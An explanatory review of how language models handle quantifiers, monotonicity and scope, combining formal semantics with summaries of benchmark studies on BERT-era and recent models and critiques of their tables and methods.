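# How language models handle quantifiers, monotonicity and scope, and what has been found inside them

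## What do quantifiers mean, and what are monotonicity and scope?

Quantifiers are words or phrases like "all", "some", "no", "most", "few" and "at least five". A quantifier expresses a relation between two sets. In "most students passed", the sets are the students and the people who passed, and the sentence is true if more students passed than did not. Quantifiers help determine what follows from a sentence. "No students passed" implies that no first-year students passed, but "some students passed" doesn't imply that some first-years did. Linguists call this behaviour monotonicity. When a sentence has two quantifiers, as in "every child climbed a tree", their relative scope, meaning the order in which they apply, can change the sentence's meaning.

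A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. These models fluently produce sentences with quantifiers such as "most" and "few", but we can't tell from this fluency whether they compute with the meanings of those words or rely on cues that usually accompany them. To find out, we need an exact account of what the words mean, which logicians and linguists have developed.

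### Truth conditions

Generalized quantifier theory treats the meaning of a quantifier as a relation between sets. Gottlob Frege had this idea in the 1870s, but Westerståhl's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that the logicians who took up the subject in the 1950s did not know that part of his work. Mostowski's *On a generalization of quantifiers* (1957) defined a quantifier as a property of one set. Under this definition, "for every x" stands for the property of being the whole universe and "there is an x" for the property of being non-empty. Other properties can be added, such as having infinitely many members. Per Lindström extended the definition to relations between several sets in 1966. Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper applied the theory to English in 1981, and Westerståhl counts their work among its first serious applications to natural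 language.

The noun after the quantifier names the restrictor, A. The rest of the sentence names the nuclear scope, B. Let p be the number of As that are in B, and f the number of As that are not. If six out of ten students passed, p is 6 and f is 4.

| Quantifier | True when | "… students passed" |
|---|---|---|
| all | A ⊆ B, so f = 0 | false |
| some | A ∩ B is not empty, so p ≥ 1 | true |
| no | A ∩ B is empty, so p = 0 | false |
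| most | p > f | true |
| at least n | p ≥ n | true for n up to 6 |
| exactly n | p = n | true only for n = 6 |
| few | p < k, for a threshold k from context | false unless k is above 6 |
| many | p ≥ k, for a threshold k from context | true unless k is above 6 |

Several entries involve a choice that is easy to miss in a test of language models. On the modern definition, "all students passed" is true when there are no students, so it entails "some students passed" only if there are students; Aristotle took "all" to guarantee that there are. The literature is also divided on whether a bare numeral means an exact number. Walsh (2026), in *The Generalized Quantifiers of Natural Language Are Predicatively Definable*, gives "two" the condition "exactly two", while Ruys and Winter, in *Quantifier Scope in Formal Linguistics*, distinguish "three" from "exactly three". Finally, a speaker who says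 that some students passed often suggests that not all did, but this suggestion is not part of the truth conditions, because the sentence is still true if all of them passed.

"Few" and "many" are harder because the table does not specify how to set the threshold, which may be a count or a share of the restrictor. *Interleaving Logic and Counting* (van Benthem and Icard, 2025) describes a relative sense of "many" that compares the rate among the As with the rate overall. Suppose the ten students, six of whom passed, are among a hundred candidates. Six out of ten is many if thirty of the hundred passed, but not if eighty did. A test item with "many" therefore has no correct answer unless a standard of comparison is given.

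Quantifiers that combine with a noun are conservative, with the relative sense of "many" as an apparent exception. A quantifier Q is conservative if Q(A, B) holds exactly when Q(A, A ∩ B) does. For example, "most students passed" means the same as "most students are students who passed". By a formula that Walsh gives, a universe of two things allows 65,536 relations between sets, of which only 512 are conservative.

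"Most" is also unusual because first-order logic cannot define it. First-order logic is the standard logic of "for every x" (∀x) and "there is an x" (∃x), together with identity and connectives such as "and", "not" and "if". "All students passed" becomes ∀x(student(x) → passed(x)), and "some students passed" becomes ∃x(student(x) ∧ passed(x)). First-order logic can also express numerals, but the formulas are long. Van Benthem and Icard explain that a formula for "at least n" uses n existential quantifiers, plus clauses stating that the n individuals are distinct.

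The formula for "at least fifty" is thus long but finite. "Most" has no such fixed number, and no first-order formula can express it. For any k, a first-order formula with k quantifiers cannot distinguish two classes if at least k students passed and at least k failed in both. It therefore has the same truth value for a class with k passes and k failures as for a class with k + 1 passes and k failures. But "most students passed" is false of the first class and true of the second, so the formula does not mean "most".

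"All" and "some" can be reduced to statements about the whole universe with the help of a connective, but "most" needs two sets, even if we add a quantifier of Mostowski's one-set kind meaning "for most things x". Suppose the universe contains the ten students and ninety other things. "For most x, if x is a student then x passed" is true even if every student failed, because the ninety non-students satisfy the conditional. "For most x, x is a student and x passed" is false even if every student passed, because only ten of the hundred things are students.

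Quantifiers also differ in how much memory it takes to check them. Checking "all" means going through the students one by one and stopping at the first failure. Checking "at least five" takes a tally that never has to go beyond five. Checking "most" means tracking the margin between passes and failures, which can grow with the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related theorem, proved by van Benthem in 1986, that the quantifiers definable in first-order logic are exactly those that a finite automaton can recognise if it ignores the order of the items and never returns to a state it has left. No finite automaton can recognise "most", but a pushdown automaton, which has a stack for memory, can.

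There can also be more than one procedure for checking the same truth condition. Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, describe two for "most". One estimates the two numbers and compares them. The other pairs each pass with a failure until one side runs out, which leaves two unpaired passes in the example. Both procedures give the same answer in every situation, so a right answer alone does not show which one was used.

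### Monotonicity

Monotonicity concerns what happens to the truth of a sentence when one of the two sets grows or shrinks. Each argument of a quantifier has its own direction:

- Q is upward monotone in its nuclear scope if Q(A, B) and B ⊆ B′ together imply Q(A, B′).
- Q is downward monotone in its nuclear scope if Q(A, B) and B′ ⊆ B together imply Q(A, B′).
- Q is upward monotone in its restrictor if Q(A, B) and A ⊆ A′ together imply Q(A′, B).
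- Q is downward monotone in its restrictor if Q(A, B) and A′ ⊆ A together imply Q(A′, B).

"Downward entailing" means the same as "downward monotone". In the table, first-years are a subset of the students, and those who passed with distinction are a subset of those who passed.

| Quantifier | Restrictor | Nuclear scope | A valid inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | downward | upward | All students passed, so all first-years passed |
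| some | upward | upward | Some first-years passed, so some students passed |
| no | downward | downward | No students passed, so no students passed with distinction |
| most | neither | upward | Most students passed with distinction, so most students passed |
| at least n | upward | upward | At least five first-years passed, so at least five students passed |
| exactly n | neither | neither | None of this kind |
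| few, as a count | downward | downward | Few students passed, so few first-years passed |
| few, as a share | neither | downward | Few students passed, so few students passed with distinction |
| many, as a count | upward | upward | Many first-years passed, so many students passed |
| many, as a share | neither | upward | Many students passed with distinction, so many students passed |

"Most" is neither downward nor upward monotone in its restrictor. For example, if six of ten students passed but none of the three first-years did, "most students passed" is true and "most first-years passed" is false. Shrinking the restrictor can therefore make a true sentence false, so "most" is not downward monotone. In the same case, "most first-years failed" is true, since all three did, while "most students failed" is false, since only four of ten did. Enlarging the restrictor can therefore also make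 a true sentence false, so "most" is not upward monotone. This happens because changing the restrictor can change the two numbers that "most" compares by different amounts.

The rows for "few" and "many" are based on a threshold that stays fixed when the sets change, but on the relative sense of "many" the threshold can move. If thirty of a hundred candidates passed, including six of the ten students, then many of the students passed, because their rate of 60 per cent is above the overall rate of 30 per cent. Suppose the predicate is widened to "passed or got a second attempt", which covers all ninety of the other candidates but still only the same six students. The students' rate is still 60 per cent, but the overall rate is now 96 per cent, so the sentence has become false although B has only grown. "Few" and "many" are therefore poor choices for testing monotonicity unless the context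 fixes a threshold.

When one phrase sits inside another, the direction of monotonicity at a position depends on everything that takes scope over it, not just the nearest quantifier. Negation reverses the direction in both of a quantifier's arguments. "All students passed" is downward monotone in "students", so "not all students passed" is upward monotone in "students". Two reversals cancel. In "no student who passed every exam complained", "exam" is in the restrictor of "every", and that whole phrase is in the restrictor of "no". Both restrictors are downward monotone, so the position of "exam" is upward monotone. If all exams are tests, the sentence therefore entails "no student who passed every test complained".

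Grammar is sensitive to the same distinction. Negative polarity items, such as "ever" and "any", are acceptable mainly in downward monotone contexts, so "no one will ever succeed" is acceptable but "someone will ever succeed" is not. This gives researchers a second kind of language model behaviour to test, but it also complicates the research, because ordinary text contains visible words that tend to occur in downward monotone contexts.

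A correct monotonicity inference is evidence that a reasoner can handle monotonicity, but not that it understands the whole meaning of the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a sentence saying that most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home. Semanticists disagree about the sentence's exact truth conditions, yet speakers readily infer from it that most of these Americans speak the language at home or at work. Apparently they need only know that "most" is upward monotone in its nuclear scope. A reasoner can therefore draw the right conclusion from the direction of monotonicity alone, without working out when the premise is true.

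People find some quantifiers harder than others. Barwise and Cooper proposed that monotone quantifiers should be easier to process than non-monotone ones, and upward monotone ones easier than downward monotone ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a 2005 experiment by Bart Geurts and Frans van der Slik, which asked people to judge inferences, largely supported these predictions. It also describes a 2019 study in which Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik trained neural networks on artificial quantifiers. The networks learned monotone quantifiers faster than non-monotone ones, but showed no detectable difference between conservative and non-conservative ones. Doing worse on "no" than on "some" therefore does not prove that a model lacks the meaning of "no", since people also find downward monotone quantifiers harder.

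### Scope

Two quantifiers in one sentence can apply in either order. "Every child climbed a tree" has these readings:

- Surface scope: ∀x(child(x) → ∃y(tree(y) ∧ climbed(x, y))). Each child climbed some tree, possibly a different one each time.
- Inverse scope: ∃y(tree(y) ∧ ∀x(child(x) → climbed(x, y))). There is one tree that all the children climbed.

With the quantifiers exchanged, "a child climbed every tree" has these:

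- Surface scope: ∃x(child(x) ∧ ∀y(tree(y) → climbed(x, y))). One child climbed all the trees.
- Inverse scope: ∀y(tree(y) → ∃x(child(x) ∧ climbed(x, y))). For each tree there is some child who climbed it, possibly a different one each time.

In a surface scope reading, the quantifier that comes earlier in the sentence applies first. É. Kiss and Pafel (2017) call this direct scope in *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*. It is the default reading, and Barker (2014), in *Scope*, describes the preference for it as robust across constructions and languages.

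In both sentences, the reading on which "a" applies first entails the reading on which "every" does. Suppose there is one tree, the oak, that all the children climbed. Then each child climbed some tree, namely the oak. The converse fails as soon as the children choose different trees. Three children, Ann, Ben and Cem, give these possibilities for "every child climbed a tree":

| What happened | Inverse scope: one tree for all | Surface scope: some tree for each |
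|---|---|---|
| All three climbed the oak | true | true |
| Ann climbed the oak, Ben the elm, Cem the ash | false | true |
| Ann and Ben climbed the oak, Cem climbed nothing | false | false |

No situation makes the inverse reading of "every child climbed a tree" true and the surface reading false. Someone with only the surface reading will therefore accept the sentence in exactly the same situations as someone with both, so acceptance doesn't show whether a speaker, or a model, has the inverse reading. "A child climbed every tree" is more useful, because there the inverse reading is the weaker one. If a different child climbed each tree, and no child climbed them all, only the inverse reading is true, so anyone who accepts the sentence must have that reading. Ruys and Winter prefer examples of this form for that reason, but concede that not all speakers have firm intuitions about them.

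They also describe ways to avoid the entailment. One is to choose quantifiers whose readings are independent, as in "exactly three children climbed a tree". Suppose there are five children. If three climbed the oak and two the elm, the surface reading is false, because five children climbed a tree, but the inverse reading is true, because exactly three climbed the oak. If three children each climbed a different tree and the other two stayed on the ground, the surface reading is true and the inverse reading is false. Another way is to add a sentence with a pronoun. "Every child climbed a tree. It was very old" makes sense only if all the children climbed the same tree. Putting the sentence under "it is not the case that" reverses the entailment and should help too, but Ruys and Winter report that people's judgements of such sentences are uncertain.

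Plausibility can also mislead judgments about which readings a sentence has. "Some inhabitant of every midwestern city participated" has a natural reading with a different person for each city, and hardly anyone considers the alternative, in which a single person lives in all of them. That might be only because the alternative is absurd. Ruys and Winter therefore compare it with "someone who inhabits every midwestern city participated", which strikes people as odd. People would take the sensible reading if it were available, so the grammar must exclude it. Ruys and Winter conclude that the safe evidence for a missing reading is a sentence in which that reading would be the only plausible one. Similarly, a language model may settle on the right reading from what it has learned about cities and people, without using the quantifiers at all.

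### Hidden states, inference tasks and heuristics

A language model turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden states of the last layer. If a model represents that a noun is in a downward monotone position, that information must be somewhere in the hidden states. Researchers look for it with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from hidden states. To check whether the model uses the information, they use interchange interventions, which replace part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another input.

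Much of the behavioural evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. "All students passed" entails "all first-years passed", contradicts "no first-years passed" (provided that there are first-years) and leaves "some first-years complained" open. Many of the models in this literature were fine-tuned for the task, meaning that researchers trained them further on labelled pairs of premises and hypotheses after their general training on text. Fine-tuning makes a model answer in the right format, but the model can also learn regularities specific to those examples.

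Some of those regularities are lexical heuristics, rules that depend on particular words or word pairs and often give the right answer without computing the logical relation. For example, a model might learn to answer "entails" whenever the premise contains "every" and the hypothesis replaces the noun after it with a more specific one. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "every student passed" and the hypothesis is "every first-year passed". But it would also say that "no student who passed every test complained" entails "no student who passed every exam complained", which is wrong because a student may have passed every exam, failed some other test and complained.

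## Which quantifiers do models get wrong when judging truth and inference?

Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard found in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (2022) that about one hypothesis in ten in the standard English NLI benchmarks contains a quantifier. They searched SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of everyday sentence pairs, and ANLI, whose pairs people wrote to fool existing models. Of the 3,131 quantifiers they found, 54 per cent are bare numerals such as "two", and another 36 per cent are "all", "some" and close relatives such as "everyone" and "several". "Most" occurs only 78 times. A model could get every "most" item in MultiNLI wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of its overall score, so a high score on these benchmarks is almost no evidence that a model understands "most".

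### Errors in ordinary benchmarks

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, on NLI data and broke down their accuracy by the quantifier in the hypothesis. The figures combine results from all three benchmarks.

| Quantifier | Cases | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare numeral | 1,688 | 84.8 | 87.8 |
| all | 611 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| some, several, many | 517 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
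| more than k, at least k | 85 | 73.0 | 68.2 |
| most | 78 | 74.4 | 80.9 |
| few, a few | 46 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| each other | 44 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| less than k | 24 | 66.7 | 91.7 |
| percentage | 18 | 94.4 | 72.2 |
| between p and k | 10 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| fraction | 9 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| any quantifier | 3,131 | 83.3 | 85.5 |
| all hypotheses | | 84.4 | 87.3 |

Quantifiers as a group lower the models' scores by only one or two points. Cui and colleagues conclude that proportional quantifiers, such as "most" and "few", are harder for the models than quantifiers that depend on a count.

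The pooled figures can mislead, though, because many cases of some quantifiers come from the harder benchmark, ANLI. "More than k" looks as hard as "most", but 40 of its 85 cases come from ANLI, where both models do badly on almost everything. On SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT got 42 of the other 45 right. By contrast, 74 of the 78 cases of "most" come from MultiNLI. BERT got 57 of those right and RoBERTa got 61, while their overall accuracy on MultiNLI would predict about 64 and 66. That is some sign of a specific difficulty with "most", but the difference is only about seven extra errors for BERT and five for RoBERTa.

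The row for "few" is harder to interpret because the search patterns did not separate "few", which is downward monotone, from "a few", which is upward monotone. When Cui and colleagues looked through the items with percentages, they found that the premise and the hypothesis usually contained the same percentage, so the model had little to infer.

They also used XNLI, a set of MultiNLI-style items that translators put into other languages. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM, only on English, then tested them on English, Arabic, Chinese, German, Spanish and Vietnamese. Quantifiers did not lower overall accuracy on this set. Across the six languages, mBERT scored 73.3 per cent on hypotheses with a quantifier and 72.4 per cent on the whole set, while XLM scored 73.0 and 72.3 per cent. Accuracy on "most" was again low, at 57.4 per cent for mBERT and 55.6 per cent for XLM, but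 these scores come from the same nine sentences in six languages.

Cui and colleagues report that quantifiers lowered accuracy in Chinese and Vietnamese and raised it in Arabic and German. The Chinese drop was less than one point for XLM and apparently about two points for mBERT. The paper prints mBERT's Chinese accuracy as 88.9 per cent overall and 67.1 with a quantifier, but the average in the same row implies an overall figure of about 69.

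### GQNLI

Ordinary benchmarks contain few difficult quantifiers, so Cui and colleagues built a test set called GQNLI. They took ten premises from SNLI and ANLI, wrote hypotheses for them, and kept 100 pairs that a fine-tuned RoBERTa misclassified or classified with low confidence. They expanded these to 300 pairs by changing words other than the quantifiers, for example replacing "dogs" with "cats". The three possible answers are equally common, so guessing gives 33 per cent accuracy.

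In one item, the premise describes six children on a mountain, two thirds of them in red tops and one third in green. The hypothesis is that between 80 and 90 per cent of the children do not wear red tops. The premise contradicts this, because only a third do not wear red. A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa-v3, a model from 2021, correctly identified the contradiction. When Cui and colleagues changed red to beige and green to cyan, which does not affect the arithmetic, it answered incorrectly. It got only one of 21 "between" cases right (4.8 per cent), so the original item was its only success with that quantifier and may have been luck.

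The best of the eleven fine-tuned models, another version of DeBERTa-v3, scored 48 per cent overall. It did best on "some" (81.5 per cent) and "most" (66.7), and worst on "less than k" (33.3) and "between" (28.6). Nine of the eleven models did better on "most" than on the test set as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect from the MultiNLI figures.

GQNLI is too small to settle the disagreement. It has 18 cases of "most", probably six handwritten pairs in three versions each. It has nine cases of "few", all of which also contain a negation, so nobody can tell which of the two caused an error. Cui and colleagues also looked for pairs that were hard for RoBERTa, so the scores do not estimate how often models misjudge quantifiers in ordinary text.

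Models also differed in which answer they favoured. In 63 of the 100 original pairs, the answer depends on knowing that one group is part of another. For example, if five of six dogs are running, nothing follows about whether the sixth is sitting. On these pairs and their variants, a fine-tuned version of the model ELECTRA scored 52.5 per cent when the right answer was "entails" or "contradicts", but only 3.3 per cent when it was "neither". One version of DeBERTa-v3, whose training data had merged "contradicts" and "neither" into one label, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 17.2 per cent when the answer was "entails" or "contradicts" and 86.7 per cent when it was "neither". A model's score on a given quantifier can therefore depend heavily on which answer is correct in the few items that contain it.

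### Model checking

Madusanka, Zahid and colleagues (2023), in *Not all quantifiers are equal*, raised a more basic objection to this kind of test. The right answer to an NLI item often depends on common sense and background knowledge, so a model may get an item with a quantifier wrong for reasons unrelated to the quantifier.

In an example from Cui and colleagues, a Spanish premise states that more than three people were injured in an accident, and the hypothesis is that four people were involved. The multilingual model XLM-R answered "entails", while the benchmark's label is "neither". Whether the model was wrong depends on the meaning of the bare numeral "four", which is disputed. If it means "at least four", the model was right, because if more than three people were injured, at least four were involved. If it means "exactly four", the label is right, because more than four people may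 have been injured, or others may have been involved without injury.

Madusanka and colleagues used model checking instead. They describe a small world in text, and the model must say whether a quantified sentence is true of it. A program generates each item as follows:

1. It draws 8 to 14 people's names and 5 to 10 nouns, mostly for professions.
2. It picks two of the nouns, sometimes negates one or both, and builds a sentence such as "at least 3 musicians are guitarists" or "most non-artists are not bee-keepers".
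3. It chooses "true" or "false" at random as the correct answer.
4. It generates random worlds until it finds one in which the sentence has that truth value.
5. It writes out the facts of that world in English.

The program chooses the answer before it generates the world so that a model can't score well by using only the quantifier. In a random world, sentences with "all" or an exact number are usually false, and sentences with "some" are usually true.

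The study compares "all", "some", "most", "few", bare numerals and four numerical phrases such as "at most k". It treats a bare numeral as exact. In the notation introduced earlier, "most" is true if p > f and "few" is true if p < f. These are the standard conditions, as given in *Reasoning with Natural Language* (Batawala Acharige, 2025), a thesis by the study's first author. The 2023 paper prints both with an extra factor of ½, which would make "most students passed" true if four out of ten did. Even under the standard conditions, "few students passed" is true when four out of ten passed, although a speaker might not call that few.

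Madusanka and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 8,000 items per quantifier and tested them on another 4,000 each. They also tested models with no training on the task, using smaller worlds of three to six people because results on the larger worlds were uninformative. Flan-T5 in the table is a Google model trained to follow instructions. Half the sentences are true, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

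| Quantifier | Flan-T5-large, trained on the task (%) | Flan-T5-xxl, untrained on it (%) | ChatGPT, untrained on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most k | 96.6 | 50.6 | 42.9 |
| less than k | 95.1 | 63.0 | 48.5 |
| more than k | 94.9 | 86.5 | 82.6 |
| at least k | 94.2 | 87.1 | 84.1 |
| some | 92.2 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| all | 91.4 | 59.5 | 57.8 |
| few | 91.1 | 57.6 | 44.4 |
| exactly k | 90.8 | 76.6 | 68.1 |
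| most | 90.4 | 65.7 | 54.6 |

After training, models score lowest on "most", but only about six points below the quantifier they handle best. Madusanka and colleagues note that people also find proportional quantifiers harder. They attribute the low score on exact numbers to the precision needed. For example, mistaking five items for six changes the answer for "exactly five" but not for "at least five". Combining sentences makes the task harder, and accuracy fell to about 82 per cent when "and" or "or" joined two sentences with "most".

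The ranking is quite different for the two models not trained on the task. Both do worst on "at most k", the quantifier that models do best on after training, so a quantifier's difficulty depends on training. They also answered "false" too often for "at most k" and "less than k". Madusanka and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may pick up people's difficulty with downward monotone quantifiers from human text, or they may draw on real-world knowledge, since a sentence like "less than five artists are engineers" is false in the real world.

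If the second explanation is right, it weakens the case for model checking. The method makes the correct answer independent of background knowledge, but it can't stop a model from using that knowledge.

Madusanka and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which is meant to get models to write out their reasoning. ChatGPT's overall accuracy was 62.3 per cent with or without it. But the worked example they gave the models put the answer before the explanation, so the experiment is a poor test of whether reasoning before answering helps. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *GQG*, also found quantifiers challenging for language models. They used 18,360 prompts to test Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

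### What model checking gains and loses

Model checking has two advantages over NLI benchmarks for comparing quantifiers. The correct answer follows from the stated facts and a definition, so it does not depend on an annotator's judgement. Every quantifier also appears in the same sentence frame, with the same vocabulary and the same balance of true and false. A gap between "most" and "at most k" therefore can't arise because one of them occurred in harder text, as it can in the pooled benchmark figures.

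But model checking differs from inference from a quantified premise. In model checking, the text describes the world completely, so a language model can go through the people one by one. In NLI, the premise may be "most musicians are guitarists", with no list of musicians, and the model must consider what holds in every situation where the premise is true. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other.

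The trained models may also learn patterns specific to the program that generated their 72,000 artificial training items, along with the meanings of the words. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, trained models on a related task, deciding whether a set of artificial sentences with "every", "some" and "no" was consistent. Accuracy was impressive, but closer analysis suggested that the models had overfitted to the settings used to generate the data.

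Madusanka and colleagues, however, found that their trained models lost only a little accuracy when the test sentences contained higher numbers than any in training, which a memorised list of numbers would not explain. Batawala Acharige also reports earlier model-checking experiments, including tests on larger worlds than those in training, and concludes from them that models can learn logical words but fall short of learning the underlying procedure. The scores above 90 per cent thus show that a model can learn to apply these quantifiers in a narrow setting, but they are weaker evidence of how it handles the same words elsewhere.

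### Results from 2025 and 2026

The scores above are for older models. There appear to be no published GQNLI scores for models from 2025 or 2026, and no comparison of all nine of Madusanka's quantifiers on today's leading models.

The closest recent test, *Q-COMP* (Sun and Venant, 2026), is in French. It describes worlds of six shapes, some of them connected, and asks for all the shapes that fit a description such as "triangle connected to all the squares". Other versions ask for one such shape, or whether a given shape fits. The quantifiers are the French equivalents of "all", "no", "several", "at least one" and "at least two". Descriptions can nest up to four quantifiers, for example by specifying that the squares must themselves be connected to at least one circle.

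OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) was the strongest model in the study. When it wrote out its reasoning, it found the right set of shapes for 98 per cent of descriptions with one quantifier, 71 per cent with two and 30 per cent with four. It had apparently learned the individual quantifiers but could not reliably combine them.

Smaller models still made errors with single quantifiers. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, found the right set for 66 per cent of descriptions with "all", about 30 points below its scores on the other quantifiers. In 44 per cent of its errors with "all", it treated the word as requiring at least two objects of the kind mentioned. If the world contained only one triangle, for example, it would exclude a diamond connected to that triangle from the objects "connected to all the triangles". This is wrong by the formal definition, but speakers would also avoid saying "all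 the triangles" when there is only one, so these errors are weak evidence that the model lacks the meaning of "all".

GPT-4o's errors with "no" are harder to excuse. Of its 41 errors on descriptions with two quantifiers, 36 came from cases in which nothing in the world satisfied the phrase after "no". In one case, the world had no squares, and the task was to find the diamonds connected to no square that is connected to at least two diamonds. Every diamond qualifies. GPT-4o correctly wrote that no diamond could be connected to a square because there were none, but then concluded that no diamond qualified.

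Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the smaller models unequally, raising accuracy by about 16 points for Qwen2.5-14B but by only about four for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

The order of difficulty is different again for models that take images as well as text. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that "many" was the hardest quantifier in every language tested, while "a few" was the easiest for models without special training in reasoning. The paper calls the result for "many" unexpected, because the formal definition of "many" is no more complex than that of "most". One possible reason is that "many" has no fixed threshold, so a model may apply a reasonable standard that differs from the one used for scoring.

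Models can also use a variety of quantifiers without using them correctly. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), four models wrote quantified statements about tables, and a program checked whether they were true. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters used the most varied quantifiers, but its statements were less accurate. Human annotators disagreed with the program in 211 cases, and in 172 of these it had rejected a true statement, so the models' real accuracy was probably higher than the automatic scores.

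## Do models count when they judge "most" or "at least five"?

To judge exactly whether most students passed, a model has to find and count the students who passed and those who failed, then compare the counts. For "at least five", one count is enough. It isn't clear whether language models go through these steps. Their errors give some clues, and researchers have looked inside models for the separate abilities to find, count and compare.

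### Counting, pairing and estimating

Someone can judge "most" without knowing either number, either by pairing passes with failures, as described earlier, or by estimating. According to *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a test of number perception in models that take images, people recognise up to four objects quickly and almost without error. For larger numbers they rely on an approximate sense of number, whose errors grow in proportion to the number. This pattern follows Weber's law, under which the ease of telling two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Fifty dots are about as easy to tell from a hundred as five hundred are from a thousand, but fifty are hard to tell from fifty-five. Kuhnle and Copestake report that a typical adult can distinguish quantities in a ratio of 7 to 8 with 75 per cent accuracy.

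Estimating, pairing and counting should produce different errors. Estimating gets harder as the ratio of passes to failures approaches one to one. Pairing gets harder when the two kinds of object are in separate parts of a picture, because the partners are far apart. Someone who counts without mistakes will judge 51 out of 100 as reliably as 90 out of 100, however the objects are arranged.

In 2009 Paul Pietroski and colleagues used these differences to study how people judge "most". They showed people pictures for a fifth of a second, and the errors were consistent with estimation, even in some situations where another method would have worked better. *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'* (2019) describes later work in which researchers objected that such short displays may force people to estimate, and found that participants who completed more trials were more likely to report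 estimating. People may therefore choose a method because of the demands of the task rather than the meaning of "most".

### An image model from 2018

Kuhnle and Copestake ran a similar experiment on FiLM, a neural network that answers questions about images. They trained it from scratch on about 100,000 pictures of coloured shapes with true or false captions, which used "more than half" and "less than half" instead of "most". They trained one version on captions with a range of quantifiers and numbers, where only about 8 per cent of the captions contained "half", and another on captions that all contained "half".

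The test pictures contained just two kinds of object, such as red squares and blue squares, in ratios from 1:2 to 7:8. The objects were scattered at random, placed in mixed pairs or separated into two sides. The table gives the accuracy of the version trained on many quantifiers.

| Ratio | Random (%) | Paired (%) | Separated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 2:3 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
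| 3:4 | 97 | 96 | 92 |
| 4:5 | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| 5:6 | 91 | 90 | 81 |
| 6:7 | 88 | 88 | 77 |
| 7:8 | 85 | 82 | 72 |

The network's accuracy fell steadily as the two groups became closer in size, as Weber's law predicts. It dropped to 75 per cent at a ratio of about 9:10 for random and paired pictures and about 6:7 for separated ones, close to the human figure of 7:8. Kuhnle and Copestake concluded that the network had learned something like an approximate sense of number.

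The evidence for pairing is weaker. Separating the objects lowered accuracy, as expected if the network paired them. But it should then have done best on the paired pictures, and the network did slightly better on the random ones. The version trained only on "half" was about as accurate on separated pictures as on paired ones.

Kuhnle and Copestake argue that the drop was not simply due to lack of practice with nearly equal groups, which were rare in the training pictures. Lack of practice, they say, would have caused a more sudden drop, and a larger one in the version that saw few captions with "half", but they observed neither. They also point out that a network like FiLM processes a picture in a fixed number of steps, so it was unlikely to learn to count objects one by one. Their experiment could therefore distinguish estimating from pairing, but it provides little evidence about language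 models that can write out a list and count as they go.

### Thresholds for "many" and "more than half"

In *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) put both numbers in the prompt, so the model didn't have to find or count anything. It answered yes or no to prompts such as "There are 500 balls. 234 of them are yellow. Are many balls yellow?" It only had to compare the proportion with a threshold, which is fixed for "more than half", but the model has to supply its own for "many" and "few".

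The study's title refers to the theory that a word's meaning can be derived from how people use it. Language models learn from how words are used in text, so a common view is that they should be good at vague words such as "many", whose meaning depends on convention, and worse at exact phrases such as "more than half". Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction.

The researchers wrote 1,000 questions for each of "many", "few", "more than half" and "less than half", with totals from 10 to 1,000 and ordinary nouns such as "bicycles" and "cups". They recruited 100 native English speakers per quantifier, told them not to use a calculator, and excluded 38 of the 400 for failing attention checks. They gave the same questions, in five wordings, to 15 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

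They used the answers to infer a threshold for each quantifier. People's threshold for "many", for example, is the lowest proportion that a majority of them accept as "many". They then measured how many percentage points each model's threshold was from the human one.

Zhang and colleagues report that models were closer to people on exact quantifiers than on vague ones, the opposite of what the common view predicts. The only exception they mention is a group of small models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), which were about as far from people as possible on both kinds. But the paper's averages do not fit this account well. The table gives them in percentage points, and lower is better.

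| Models | many | more than half | few | less than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 15.7 | 6.7 | 27.7 | 16.8 |
| Open models, instruction-tuned | 16.1 | 30.9 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Open models, not instruction-tuned | 21.0 | 31.3 | 16.3 | 34.1 |

Only the GPT models are closer to people on the exact quantifiers. Swapping the column labels would not resolve this, because the GPT models' results would then contradict the finding. Either the table contains an error or the result does not hold for the open models in general.

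Zhang and colleagues also checked whether thresholds changed with the total number of objects. People's thresholds did not, but GPT-4's thresholds for "many" and "few" fell as the total rose, while its thresholds for the exact quantifiers hardly moved. Such a model might accept 300 out of 1,000 as "many", but not 30 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be applying a fixed count instead of a proportion. "Many" has a count reading in English, so these models may have chosen a different reading from people rather than misunderstood the word.

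GPT-4o made a different mistake. Its percentage thresholds for "more than half" and "less than half" rose with the total, although half is 50 per cent of any total.

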